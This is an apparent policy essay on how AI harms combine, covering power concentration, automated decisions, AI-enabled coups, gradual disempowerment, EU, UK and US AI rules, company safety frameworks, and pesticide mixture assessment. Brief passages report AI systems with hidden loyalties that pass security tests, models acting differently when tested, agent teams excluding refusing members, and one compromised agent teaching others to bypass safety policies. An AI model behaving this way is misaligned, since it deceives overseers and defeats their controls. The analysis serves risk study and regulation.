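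*Agentic Microphysics* (2026) argues that the same could happen in much larger populations, where agents that would never spread false information on their own might amplify it by reacting to one another, but it doesn't measure this effect. *HARP* (2026) proposes a way to measure such effects, which is to divide the harm across a whole group of agents by the harm in the part an attacker corrupted. A ratio of 5 would mean that the whole group suffered five times as much harm as that part. This is useful for finding systems where failures spread, but it doesn't distinguish spreading from synergy. If one agent makes an error and four others copy it without making it any worse, the ratio is also 5.

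### From experiments to societies

None of these experiments tests whether AI harms reduce a society's capacity to respond. Bales supports that part of his argument mainly with historical evidence of varying quality.

A substantial literature covering many societies supports the idea that inequality leads to instability. This applies to AI only if AI increases inequality for long enough to matter, and Bales acknowledges that new kinds of work might make up for the jobs lost. The argument about insulated elites is weaker. Bales cites Jared Diamond, who argues that such elites contributed to the collapse of past societies. But many societies with insulated elites didn't collapse, and a historian who starts from the collapses may give too much weight to a feature that was common everywhere.

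Covid is good evidence that one emergency can use up the capacity needed for others. It is also evidence that a society under strain can still respond, since scientists developed vaccines within a year. As for public knowledge, Bales himself thought in early 2025 that disinformation campaigns had probably had little effect on election results, though he expected this might change as AI improved.

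The step from a weakened society to a permanent catastrophe is conjecture, and Bales calls all three of his routes speculative. Sienicki and Sienicki explain that this step is hard to support because even many years without recovery don't prove that a society will never recover. Anyone who predicts a permanent collapse therefore has to explain what would keep preventing every kind of recovery. They give no probabilities of their own.

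*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) instead uses invented scenarios about AI agents trading in an electricity market and AI agents involved in social welfare. In the electricity market, agents might all buy or sell at once and make prices unstable, or learn to keep prices high. In the welfare system, they might end up scoring citizens without anyone having decided that they should. The paper describes research on these risks as only beginning. Like Kasirzadeh's story about 2040, its scenarios can help a regulator decide which harms to look for but can't show how likely those harms are.

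Expert surveys have estimated the likelihood of individual AI harms, but not yet of combinations. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, conducted in three rounds in late 2025. The experts rated 24 risks, each rating only those they knew about, and could revise their answers after seeing other people's. For 18 of the risks, they gave on average at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe within five years if nobody took extra precautions. The paper defines a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to society, a threshold far below extinction.

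Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring a high overall chance of disaster from these figures, because they didn't ask the experts for one and the disasters are probably correlated. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 85%. If one event would trigger them all, it would be no higher than the largest single estimate, about 22% for dangerous AI capabilities. The categories also overlap, since an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The experts specialise in AI risk, not forecasting, and specialists tend to give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasts do.

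The survey includes one possible interaction that could weaken the response to AI harms. The experts considered AI developers and governments most responsible for dealing with the risks, and gave a 14–17% chance of disaster from competition between developers and from failures of governance. Saeri and colleagues point out that competition could weaken both developers' precautions and government regulation, because it penalises careful developers and encourages them to lobby for weaker rules.

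Researchers could investigate this in a future survey by asking about each risk twice, once assuming that governments can still respond effectively and once assuming that they can't. The answers would still be opinions, but they would give regulators rough estimates of how much losing the ability to respond matters. Those estimates could replace invented figures like the 1% and 20% for the pandemic.

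## What happens when concentrated power meets automated decisions?

Concentrated power and automated decisions are a good pair to examine because each already has its own laws and the argument that they make each other worse is fairly specific. Rulers and company owners have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and those people could refuse. If machines do the work instead, whoever controls the machines faces fewer checks.

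### Power over a market

Digital markets have become more concentrated over the last decade, according to the European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), and a few companies now control large ecosystems of services. The EU has three kinds of rule against this. Antitrust law, including Article 102, punishes abuses of a dominant position. Merger control lets the Commission block takeovers that would harm competition. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes duties in advance on "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms other businesses need to reach customers. For example, gatekeepers must let users take their data elsewhere, and may not combine personal data from different services without consent.

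The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) reports seven gatekeepers with 23 regulated services as of April 2026. By then the Commission had opened seven non-compliance cases. Two had ended in fines, for Apple and Meta, and four were still open. The Commission concluded that the act did not need revising. Campaigners at the Open Markets Institute disagreed, saying the act would work only if legislators regularly updated it for new technologies.

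On 8 December 2026 the European Commission applied the Digital Markets Act to cloud computing for the first time, designating Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure. The Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* explains that these are the EU's two largest cloud providers, that their technical features make it hard for customers to leave, and that heavy investment in AI strengthens their position. The companies have six months to comply. Kirkwood (2026) reports in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* that they could then face fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, although the Commission is still investigating how well the act suits cloud services.

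The Commission also adopted new merger guidelines on 7 December, partly stricter and partly looser, for deals that companies notify from January 2027. The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026) emphasises the first guidance on takeovers in which a company buys a rival to shut down a product the rival is developing. The Brussels Times' *EU eases merger rules to enhance businesses' ability to compete* (2026) emphasises help for European companies seeking to grow large enough to compete globally. The Commission says it will still block deals that give a few companies too much power at consumers' expense.

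All these rules concern power over a market, and they apply only to economic activity. The DMA's two aims are *contestability*, meaning that rivals can challenge a gatekeeper on the merits of their products, and *fairness* towards the businesses that depend on the gatekeeper. Competition law does not cover a president who concentrates power by taking over the courts and the police.

### Decisions without a human

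Automated decisions can cause harm without a monopoly. In the late 2010s, Australia's Robodebt scheme estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly earnings by averaging their annual income, and demanded repayment from people who seemed to have earned too much, many of whom owed nothing. The government later accepted that the method was unlawful and refunded hundreds of thousands of people.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main protection against purely automated decisions. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended its reach by ruling, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a person's credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. A company that supplies scores to banks can therefore fall under Article 22 even though the banks do the lending.

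The Commission wants to loosen the article as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes meant to simplify EU digital law. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, both objected that this would move away from a general ban with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* then reported that an early draft from the member states had dropped the change. The member states agreed on their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* explains that the next step was to negotiate with the European Parliament. The existing article applies in the meantime.

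Other countries also regulate automated decisions, with varying strictness. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits most purely automated decisions as long as people can contest them and ask for human intervention, but keeps a stricter rule for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. China's Personal Information Protection Law lets people refuse purely automated decisions that have a major effect on them.

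Article 22 of the GDPR protects the person a decision is about. It doesn't limit how many decisions a company may automate, or protect the jobs of the people who used to make them. The GDPR also doesn't cover national security, and a separate directive covers the police.

### When nobody is left to refuse

In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Protesters got in their way, many soldiers carried out their orders half-heartedly, and lawmakers voted against the decree within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it said citizens' resistance and the passivity of soldiers and police had made the quick vote possible.

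Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that sufficiently advanced AI would remove this obstacle, even in established democracies. They describe three ways a coup could happen. A head of state or a general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. The leaders of an AI company could build systems with secret loyalties, such as military robots that pass every security test and later take part in a coup. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use its skill at planning, hacking, persuasion and weapons design to gain power until they could seize the state.

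*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar account of the state. Even a dictator needs people to staff the security forces, and they restrain him in two ways. If he does too much harm to the part of the population they come from, they may overthrow him or stand aside while others do. They can also refuse particular orders. Automation weakens both restraints, and AI surveillance could let a government stop a protest before it grows.

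Money matters as well as force, because governments that live on their citizens' taxes have a reason to keep those citizens educated, productive and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state that lives on taxes from AI companies to states that live on oil, which have less need to attend to their people. The comparison is suggestive, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one despite its large oil revenue. Perhaps good institutions can outlast the dependence on taxpayers that helped to create them, at least for some decades.

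People are an unreliable check on rulers. Officials and soldiers carried out most of the twentieth century's atrocities, and only some refused to take part. The argument rests only on the weaker claim that rulers sometimes fail because they depend on many people.

### Five banks and one supplier

A hypothetical example shows how the two harms could combine. Suppose five banks hold everyone's accounts, and a government wants to freeze those of its political opponents. Four people at each bank would have to cooperate. Assume that each of the twenty decides independently and that one refusal is enough to stop the plan. Concentration could reduce the five banks to one, and automation could reduce the four people at each bank to one executive who instructs the system.

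| Who has to cooperate | Plan succeeds if each person has a 10% chance of refusing | Plan succeeds if each person has a 50% chance of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Five banks, four people each | 12% | 0.0001% |
| One bank, four people | 66% | 6% |
| Five banks, one person each | 59% | 3% |
| One bank, one person | 90% | 50% |

When most people would obey an order, either concentrating power or automating decisions causes most of the harm on its own. Their combined effect is smaller than the sum of their separate effects, which toxicologists call antagonism. The two changes are synergistic for the orders where refusal matters most, those so outrageous that half of the people who receive them would refuse. For such an order, concentration alone raises the chance of success by about 6 percentage points and automation alone by about 3, but together they raise it by 50.

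The independence assumption is wrong, and it can either understate or overstate how strong a check the staff provide. One refusal may encourage others, which makes a large staff a stronger check than the table implies. But people also obey because everyone around them is obeying, and a government that needs only one person will try to choose someone loyal.

Merger control would probably prevent five large banks from becoming one. But suppose all five buy an AI system from the same supplier and use it to do the work of the four people. The supplier won their business with a better product and doesn't abuse its position. If the Commission designates the supplier as a gatekeeper, the supplier lets the banks switch to a rival freely, though none wants to. The banks still compete for customers, and their market shares haven't changed. If the system freezes a customer's account for suspected fraud,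 the customer can ask for a human to review the case under Article 22.

The government now needs only the cooperation of the supplier's chief executive, who can change the criteria for suspicion at all five banks overnight. Using the system against political opponents would be illegal, partly because the GDPR restricts the use of data about people's political opinions. But every earlier step was lawful, and together those steps removed the people who might have refused to take part. Customers could still ask for a review, but the reviewers would see one file at a time, after the account was frozen, and might take weeks to notice what the files had in common.

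In this story, the competition authority asked whether the banks can leave their supplier, and the data protection authority asked whether a customer can reach a human. Neither asked how many people would have to agree before whoever controls the system could use it to do serious harm, or whether those people could refuse.

This is true even though the regulators talk to each other. Competition and data protection authorities sit together in a high-level group on the DMA, and the European Commission and the European Data Protection Board have been preparing joint guidelines on how the act fits with the GDPR. The guidelines' topics include moving personal data between services and access to search data, which follow from the aims of the two laws. European bank supervisors come closer to the problem because they have to consider what happens when many banks depend on one technology supplier.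 But their main concern is that the supplier might fail, whereas in the case discussed here the system works perfectly.

These two sets of rules would do even less to restrain a government that automated its own army, because neither covers that.

### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues are more concerned with a process that, unlike a coup, nobody has to plan, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state because these no longer depend on human participation. Competition between companies and between countries drives the process, as in Bales's account of systemic loss of control.

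People influence these systems partly on purpose, by voting, striking or boycotting a company. But Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that the systems depend on human work and thought. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending is now around 70%. People have money mostly because companies need their work, and their spending is why companies mostly make what people want. Culture has had a similar safeguard, because an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology even after it had no human followers.

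Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that people could use the influence they kept in one system, whether the economy, culture or the state, to regain it in another. First, power can pass between these systems whether or not it serves people. A company that replaces its workers can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising for further automation, which brings it more profits to spend. Second, fixing the problem in one system can move it to another. If AI takes most jobs and the government supports everyone with the proceeds, people will have enough to live on, but they will lose political influence as well, because they will depend on the government's payments and it will no longer need their taxes. If the state instead protected people from harmful AI-made culture, it would gain power over what they see and hear. Third, the incentives to automate affect all three systems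 at once, so people may be losing influence in each of them at the same time.

In the extreme case, people might be unable to afford food or energy even while the economy grew quickly by the usual measures. In a milder case, they would live comfortably but have very little say in decisions. Kulveit and colleagues consider even the milder case an enormous loss, and if that loss were permanent, it would be a catastrophe in the sense used in this debate.

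Each of these mechanisms has some historical support, but nobody has measured how strong they would be with AI, or how much influence people can lose before they can no longer recover it. Kulveit and colleagues list such tipping points among the questions that still need research. Labour's share of income stayed steady through a century of mechanisation, which is a reason to expect that people will find new work again. But earlier machines took over particular tasks, and the worry about AI is that it could do almost any mental work, including the work in any new jobs that appear.

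### Would more competition be enough?

Competition might keep power dispersed. If the five banks used systems from five suppliers, the government would need five executives to comply instead of one, and in the example the chance that an outrageous order succeeds would fall from 50% to 3%. Davidson and colleagues similarly recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. This seems to me the best available reply to the danger of a coup, but the suppliers would have to be independent in practice, because five companies that all rent the same model or the same cloud may offer only one chance of refusal.

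Competition protects much less against gradual disempowerment, because it is one of the causes. The harder companies compete, the greater the disadvantage to any company that keeps people in charge. Even if a competition authority fully succeeded and every market had dozens of rival firms, people could still lose influence over all of them.

### Machines that refuse

Developers could also build AI systems that refuse unlawful orders. Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to set rules against using their systems for a coup, and to have those systems audited for secret loyalties. A system that reliably refused would be a better check than people, who may obey out of fear for their jobs or families.

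However, a thousand copies of one model, unlike a thousand soldiers, will probably all refuse or all obey the same order, so anyone who finds a way to persuade or retrain one copy can do the same to the rest. Tests may not show how the copies would behave, since some models act differently when they detect that they are being tested. Teams of AI agents can also bypass members that refuse, as Shen and colleagues' teams did when they left objectors out of later emails.

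Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments may want AI officials precisely because they don't challenge authority out of personal conviction. A ruler planning a coup would hardly choose AI that might challenge him, so someone else would have to insist on it before he had control. A system that can overrule its commanders also has some power of its own, which will worry anyone who fears an AI takeover. But a ruler who replaced his army with obedient machines would risk a takeover too, and few people would be left to help him if the machines stopped obeying.

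### Stricter enforcement of one rule

If the danger depends on both harms, controlling either one should remove most of it, just as insulation workers who smoked could have avoided most of their lung cancer deaths by avoiding either asbestos or cigarettes. In the table, keeping four people at a single bank limits an outrageous order's chance of success to 6%, and keeping five separate banks limits it to 3%. This is a serious argument for separate rules, because neither regulator would need to know anything about the other's subject.

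But the rule has to preserve people's ability to refuse, and stricter enforcement of the present rules might not do that. Under Article 22, a human usually reviews one case, after the decision. For the four people at the bank to keep their ability to refuse, a rule would have to require their agreement before the system could freeze accounts on a large scale. The DMA gives the banks a right to change suppliers, but they would still share one if they all chose to stay. In both cases the regulator would need a rule with a different purpose.

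Such a rule would also be expensive to follow. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more value is lost by following a limit, the more companies gain by evading it, and countries that adopt it may fall behind those that don't. The EU's wish for larger companies and simpler data rules shows that this pressure already affects legislation. But legislators and regulators don't always give in to it, as the DMA's extension to cloud services shows.

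Finally, the whole argument may depend on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that the gradual scenarios of both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while most jobs still needed people, most people would keep their economic influence, and gradual disempowerment would stall too. A coup requires less progress, since its leaders would have to automate only the jobs of those who could stop them. The bank example requires even less, because banks already use software that freezes accounts when it detects possible fraud.

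## Do today's AI rules look at combined risks?

Today's AI rules look at combined risks to some extent. The European Union requires companies to judge the overall risk of a single AI system or model as well as its separate dangers. But none of the main AI laws in the EU, Britain or the United States requires anyone to add up the risks from different companies' systems, or to work out how one kind of harm could make another worse.

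### Europe's AI Act sorts systems by use

The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, sorts AI systems into tiers by what they are used for. It bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and classes others as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring, policing and AI inside medical devices. Companies that sell high-risk systems must manage their risks, keep records and make sure people can oversee them. Some other systems, such as chatbots, only have to meet transparency rules, and most of the rest have no special duties. Nannini, Smith and colleagues point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) that two agents with the same design can fall into different tiers. One that ranks job applicants is high-risk, while one that summarises meetings only has to meet the transparency rules.

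This approach has a practical advantage over any rule about total risk. A company that sells software for ranking CVs can look up its duties, and an inspector can check whether it met them, without either having to work out how societies collapse.

The Act requires a judgement of total risk, but only for a single system. Under Article 9, the company must make sure that both the risk remaining from each hazard and "the overall residual risk" of the system are acceptable. The company must also keep monitoring the system after selling it, including, where relevant, how it interacts with other AI systems.

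Suppose an employer buys four AI tools from four suppliers, to choose who sees a job advertisement, rank the CVs, score video interviews and mark a final test. At each stage, women get through 90% as often as men, a gap that each supplier might consider tolerable. After all four stages, women get through only about 66% as often as men (0.9⁴). American federal guidelines addressed this problem in 1978 by directing employers to check the whole selection process first, and treated any figure below 80% as a warning sign. The AI Act has no equivalent step, though European discrimination law could still hold the employer responsible for the final result.

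Nannini and colleagues worry about a harder case, in which agents from several companies work together. Each agent may comply with the Act and be safe on its own, but errors can pass from one agent to the next, and the group can still behave unsafely. It may then be unclear which supplier is responsible. An agent that runs for a long time can also make many small changes that together take it beyond what anyone assessed. Each supplier must manage the risks of its own system, but Nannini and colleagues say no EU rule explains how to assess the whole chain.

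It may even be unclear how many systems there are. If one agent delegates work to three others, they could count as one system or four, depending partly on whether the supplier also sells the three separately. The supplier has to judge the overall risk of all four agents if they are one system, but each agent has its own assessment if they are four, so the supplier's choice of what to sell separately could determine whether anyone assesses the combination.

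Testing every combination is impractical. An agent that uses one of 20 tools at each of five steps has 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible sequences. Nannini and colleagues instead recommend restricting what each agent can do. An agent that summarises emails needs permission to read them, but not to send or delete them. If the email software enforces that limit, the agent can't send or delete emails even when another agent tells it to.

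A limit on each agent can prevent harmful combinations that nobody has thought of, which is one of the better arguments for separate rules. Such limits work less well when agents cause harm by doing what they are supposed to do, as pricing algorithms did when they raised margins at German petrol stations.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* is a legal analysis and doesn't measure how often groups of compliant agents misbehave, but it cites a test by Shapira and colleagues in which one compromised agent taught others to bypass safety policies. It also concludes that a high-risk agent cannot meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways its supplier can't trace. If regulators agree, the Act may be strict about agents whose small changes add up.

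But the high-risk duties, originally due to start in August 2026, don't apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to December 2027 for systems classed by use and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Since 2 December 2026, the same law has banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. Legislators added the ban after the chatbot Grok produced large numbers of such images around the start of 2026.

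The contrast shows why legislators like separate rules. They could define one visible harm precisely and ban it within a year, while the broader duties had to wait, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. But they acted only after the harm had occurred, which would be too late for a catastrophe.

Separate laws can also spread the evidence about one incident across several offices. Nannini and colleagues describe a healthcare agent that exposes patient data. Its operator might have to send a warning within 24 hours under cybersecurity law and a report within 72 hours under data protection law, and a financial company would have to file a third report on another timetable. The European Commission has proposed a single notification for all three, which would save paperwork and might also help one office see the whole incident.

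### An overall limit for the most capable models

The AI Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk specific to the capabilities of such models that can spread widely and has a significant impact on the EU market. This impact can come from the model's reach, or from its effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, includes the risk of one event setting off "a chain reaction" that affects an entire city or community.

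So European legislators considered cascading harm, and by counting a model's reach they partly accounted for how its many uses add up. But the definition covers only risks specific to the most advanced models. It therefore leaves out much of accumulative risk, including damage from the less powerful systems in Kasirzadeh's hypothesis and from simple software of the kind the five banks might use.

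Developers can meet these duties by following a Code of Practice, which the European Commission describes as a voluntary tool. The independent experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published in July 2025, assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. It specifies four risks that every one of them must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
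- people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

Developers must also look for other systemic risks, such as "risks from concentration of power" and risks to privacy, economic security and democratic processes. But each developer decides whether its own model poses them. It must define measurable capability levels for the four specified risks and plan precautions for each level, but it may use looser criteria for the other risks if such levels aren't suitable. Concentration of power may therefore get less scrutiny than cyberattacks, and the company assessing that risk may be the one gaining power.

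The Code lists "compounding or cascading" as one characteristic that developers should consider, meaning that "the risk can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions". It also lists interactions with other AI systems, and a tendency to collude with them, as possible sources of risk. However, these considerations mainly help developers decide which risks to put on their list. Developers then analyse the risks one by one and write scenarios for each. The Code doesn't specifically require scenarios combining risks, such as a manipulation campaign that delays the response to a cyberattack.

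It departs most clearly from component-wise regulation by requiring developers to assess the total risk as well as each separate one. A developer may proceed with a model only if it determines that both "each identified systemic risk" and "the overall systemic risk" are acceptable. So a model could in principle fail even if it passed on every separate risk.

But the Code doesn't define the overall risk or explain how to calculate it. Developers may express their estimates in words such as "moderate", and the Code has no rule for adding two moderate risks. Developers must include a safety margin for models that improve after testing, tests that miss something and safeguards that fail, but the margin isn't meant to cover the risks from other companies' models. The hundredfold margin for chemicals has a similar problem.

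A vague rule about overall risk is also hard to enforce. The European Commission, which gained the power to fine these developers in August 2026, could show that a company had skipped a test it promised to run, but would have more trouble showing that the company had misjudged its overall risk. Defenders of separate limits can reasonably argue that a precise rule about one danger may do more good than a broad rule that can't be enforced.

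The Code also lets developers do less about a particular risk, such as skipping independent external testing, when a new model seems no more dangerous than one they have already assessed. This is sensible if the new model replaces the old one, but less so if both stay in use. Developers may also disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially raise the risk. The Code doesn't clearly stop them from comparing each new model only with the one before it, so small increases could accumulate, much as Vredenburgh warns.

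All these assessments go to the European AI Office, part of the Commission, which could in principle compare them and estimate the total risk. In 2025, the experts who led the drafting doubted that it had the capacity to do this. They praised its staff but warned that "it is nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier", and recommended a team to do so.

### Britain's expert regulators

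Britain has no general AI law. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024) instead gives existing regulators five principles, including safety, to apply in their own fields. Regulators who know a field can judge how much harm an error would do there. They already have staff and legal powers, so they can act without waiting for a new law. By February 2024 the competition authority had reviewed the market for large AI models, and the data protection regulator had updated its guidance on AI.

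An earlier UK government thought that legislating before it understood the risks would make it harder to adapt to new ones, and its successor kept the approach. In May 2026 Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, listed "robust regulation at the point of use" as one of three things the government was doing to ensure that companies develop AI responsibly, according to the parliamentary record on Westminster Brief.

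The 2024 paper acknowledged that highly capable general-purpose AI was a challenge for this approach. A hospital, a bank and a newspaper may all use the same model, and no regulator is responsible for all three. In autumn 2023, the government had set up a small team, the Central AI Risk Function, to deal with risks that crossed regulatory boundaries. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a minister told Parliament that the team would study "risk factors that cut across many risks", such as models' capabilities. This is close to Bales's method of looking for factors that make many harms worse.

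The team had a broad view of AI risks but little power. It kept a register of the risks, but a minister explained in an answer on Parallel Parliament that reducing them was often another department's job. The Government Digital Service's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* encourages but doesn't require departments to share their own AI risk lists with the team. The government promised to start publishing the register in spring 2024, according to another answer on Parallel Parliament. That December, a member of the House of Lords was still asking whether the government would introduce one.

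But ministers continued to rely on the National Risk Register, the government's public list of possible emergencies. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces a February 2026 answer to an MP who wanted the government to plan for a loss of control over AI. The minister said that the register treated AI as a chronic risk. Britain's separate analysis of chronic risks covers medium-term and long-term challenges, so it could include harms that build up over years.

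In July 2026 the UK government abolished the department that housed the risk team. It divided the department's responsibilities among two other departments and the Cabinet Office, which coordinates government work, according to its *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* page. Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed* reports that Narayan, now AI minister, works from the Cabinet Office. The AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, also moved there, according to Raconteur.

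The Institute for Government, a think tank, argued that splitting the department would make coordination across government harder. If so, work on risks that span departments would suffer seriously. But the Cabinet Office already plans for pandemics and blackouts, so its officials may be better placed than those in a technology department to ask how an AI failure would make another emergency worse.

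### American laws and proposals

California's SB 53 counts only harm from a single incident of one of three kinds: a model helps someone create a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escapes the control of its developer or user. Large developers must publish a plan for assessing these dangers and report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach.

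One reason for the single-incident rule is that causation is easier to prove for a single event. A court might be able to establish that a particular model contributed to 50 particular deaths, but it would be much harder to prove how much one model had contributed to ten years of declining trust. From 2027, California's emergency services office must publish an annual summary of the incidents that developers report. This will at least start a count across companies, though it will miss harms too small to report individually.

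Congress has not passed a comparable law. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three proposals for regulating the most advanced models. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current practice. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican backer, would put government testers inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm others through unintended actions.

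The three bills would also leave stronger state laws in place. An earlier bipartisan draft, from June, would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The first version of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A single national standard is easier to follow and enforce, but if it covers only a few dangers and overrides state laws on the others, fewer rules will cover those other dangers.

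As Hashim and colleagues describe them, all three bills regulate particular models and developers, and none limits total risk. But the SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast a company's models become more capable and require meaningful human oversight of their development. Hashim and colleagues think this could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Unlike a limit on one harm, slower progress would give society more time to respond to every kind of AI harm, including those nobody had listed. However, most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start, though the government could order emergency halts almost immediately.

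### What AI companies promise to check

The European Code and California's law both rely on safety frameworks that developers write themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published one before either set of rules existed. All three frameworks set thresholds for specific dangers, but they differ in how they treat the combined risk.

| Framework | Dangers with their own thresholds | Judgement of total risk |
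|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3 (February 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI models, automated research | Regular reports assess the overall level of risk |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | No overall rating |
| Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, models that undermine human control | Judges whether the risk from each dangerous capability is acceptable |

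The main reason for separate thresholds is that developers can test them. They can measure whether a model helps a novice plan a biological attack or can break into a well-defended network. There is no similar test for how close a society is to collapse.

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, gave each model an overall risk rating equal to its highest rating in any of four categories. GPT-4o was rated medium in one category and low in the other three, so its overall rating was medium. The model behind OpenAI's deep research tool was rated medium in all four and received the same overall rating. Taking the highest rating is reasonable if one danger is much larger than the others, but not if they are similar. If each of four independent dangers had a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 3.9%, while the highest individual chance would be 1%.

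OpenAI's 2025 version dropped the overall rating. It also tracks only dangers that meet several conditions, including that the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable". A harm that builds up gradually would therefore qualify only if it could not feasibly be put right. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under this framework and now handles it through other policies, such as its rules for users. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. If disinformation weakens the response to other emergencies, Google DeepMind's choice is safer, even if manipulation alone would never cause a catastrophe.

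All three frameworks do cover one important interaction, the effect of automated AI research on other risks. An AI system that automates AI research doesn't have to hurt anyone directly, but it could make every other dangerous capability arrive sooner and leave less time to prepare. Like piperonyl butoxide, it matters mainly for its effect on other dangers. By setting a threshold for automated research, the companies have accepted that a capability can deserve a limit because it increases other risks.

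Anthropic's reports come closest to assessing total risk, but they cover only one company's models. The revision that introduced them also weakened Anthropic's promise to hold back a model if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one careful developer paused while less careful rivals continued. It thus used an argument about the combined risk from all developers to loosen a limit on itself. The argument would be weaker against a law that applied the same limit to every developer.

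## What happened when regulators took on chemical mixtures?

Unlike the main AI laws, some chemical laws have required regulators for decades to add up the risks from different companies' products. In 1996 Congress told the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to assess the combined risks of pesticides that work in the same way, and the EPA finished its first such assessment within ten years. The EU passed a comparable rule for pesticide residues in 2005, and the work under that rule should finish in 2030. The EU later considered a much simpler rule for industrial chemicals, but it has not become law.

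### Thirty-three pesticides on one scale

The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 changed how the EPA sets limits on pesticide residues in food. The EPA must consider together pesticides that share a common mechanism of toxicity, and count what people take in from every source. The Act also gave the agency ten years to review all existing limits.

The EPA first had to decide which pesticides to group together. According to a case study from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, pesticides share a mechanism if they cause the same toxic effect in the same organ or tissue through essentially the same sequence of biochemical events. Organophosphates became the first group because they all block the same nerve enzyme, acetylcholinesterase. The EPA published its reasoning in November 1998. EPA's *Cumulative Risk* (2000) tested a method on 24 organophosphates, and a preliminary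 assessment followed in December 2001.

The EPA next had to measure each pesticide's potency. Its *Revised OP Cumulative Risk Assessment* (2002) used experiments on how much each one reduced the enzyme's activity in the brains of female rats. The agency's scientists fitted a curve to each pesticide's results and chose methamidophos as the *index chemical*, the one they would compare with all the others. A pesticide's *relative potency factor* is its potency divided by that of methamidophos, so a pesticide twice as potent has a factor of 2. The EPA's outside science panel supported the approach in February 2002, and the agency released factors for 33 organophosphates that April.

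The EPA then estimated how much of each pesticide people took in from food, drinking water and products used around the home. It converted every dose into the amount of methamidophos that would have the same effect, and added up the results. If $d_i$ is the dose of pesticide $i$ and $RPF_i$ is its relative potency factor, the combined dose is

$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{n} RPF_i \times d_i$$

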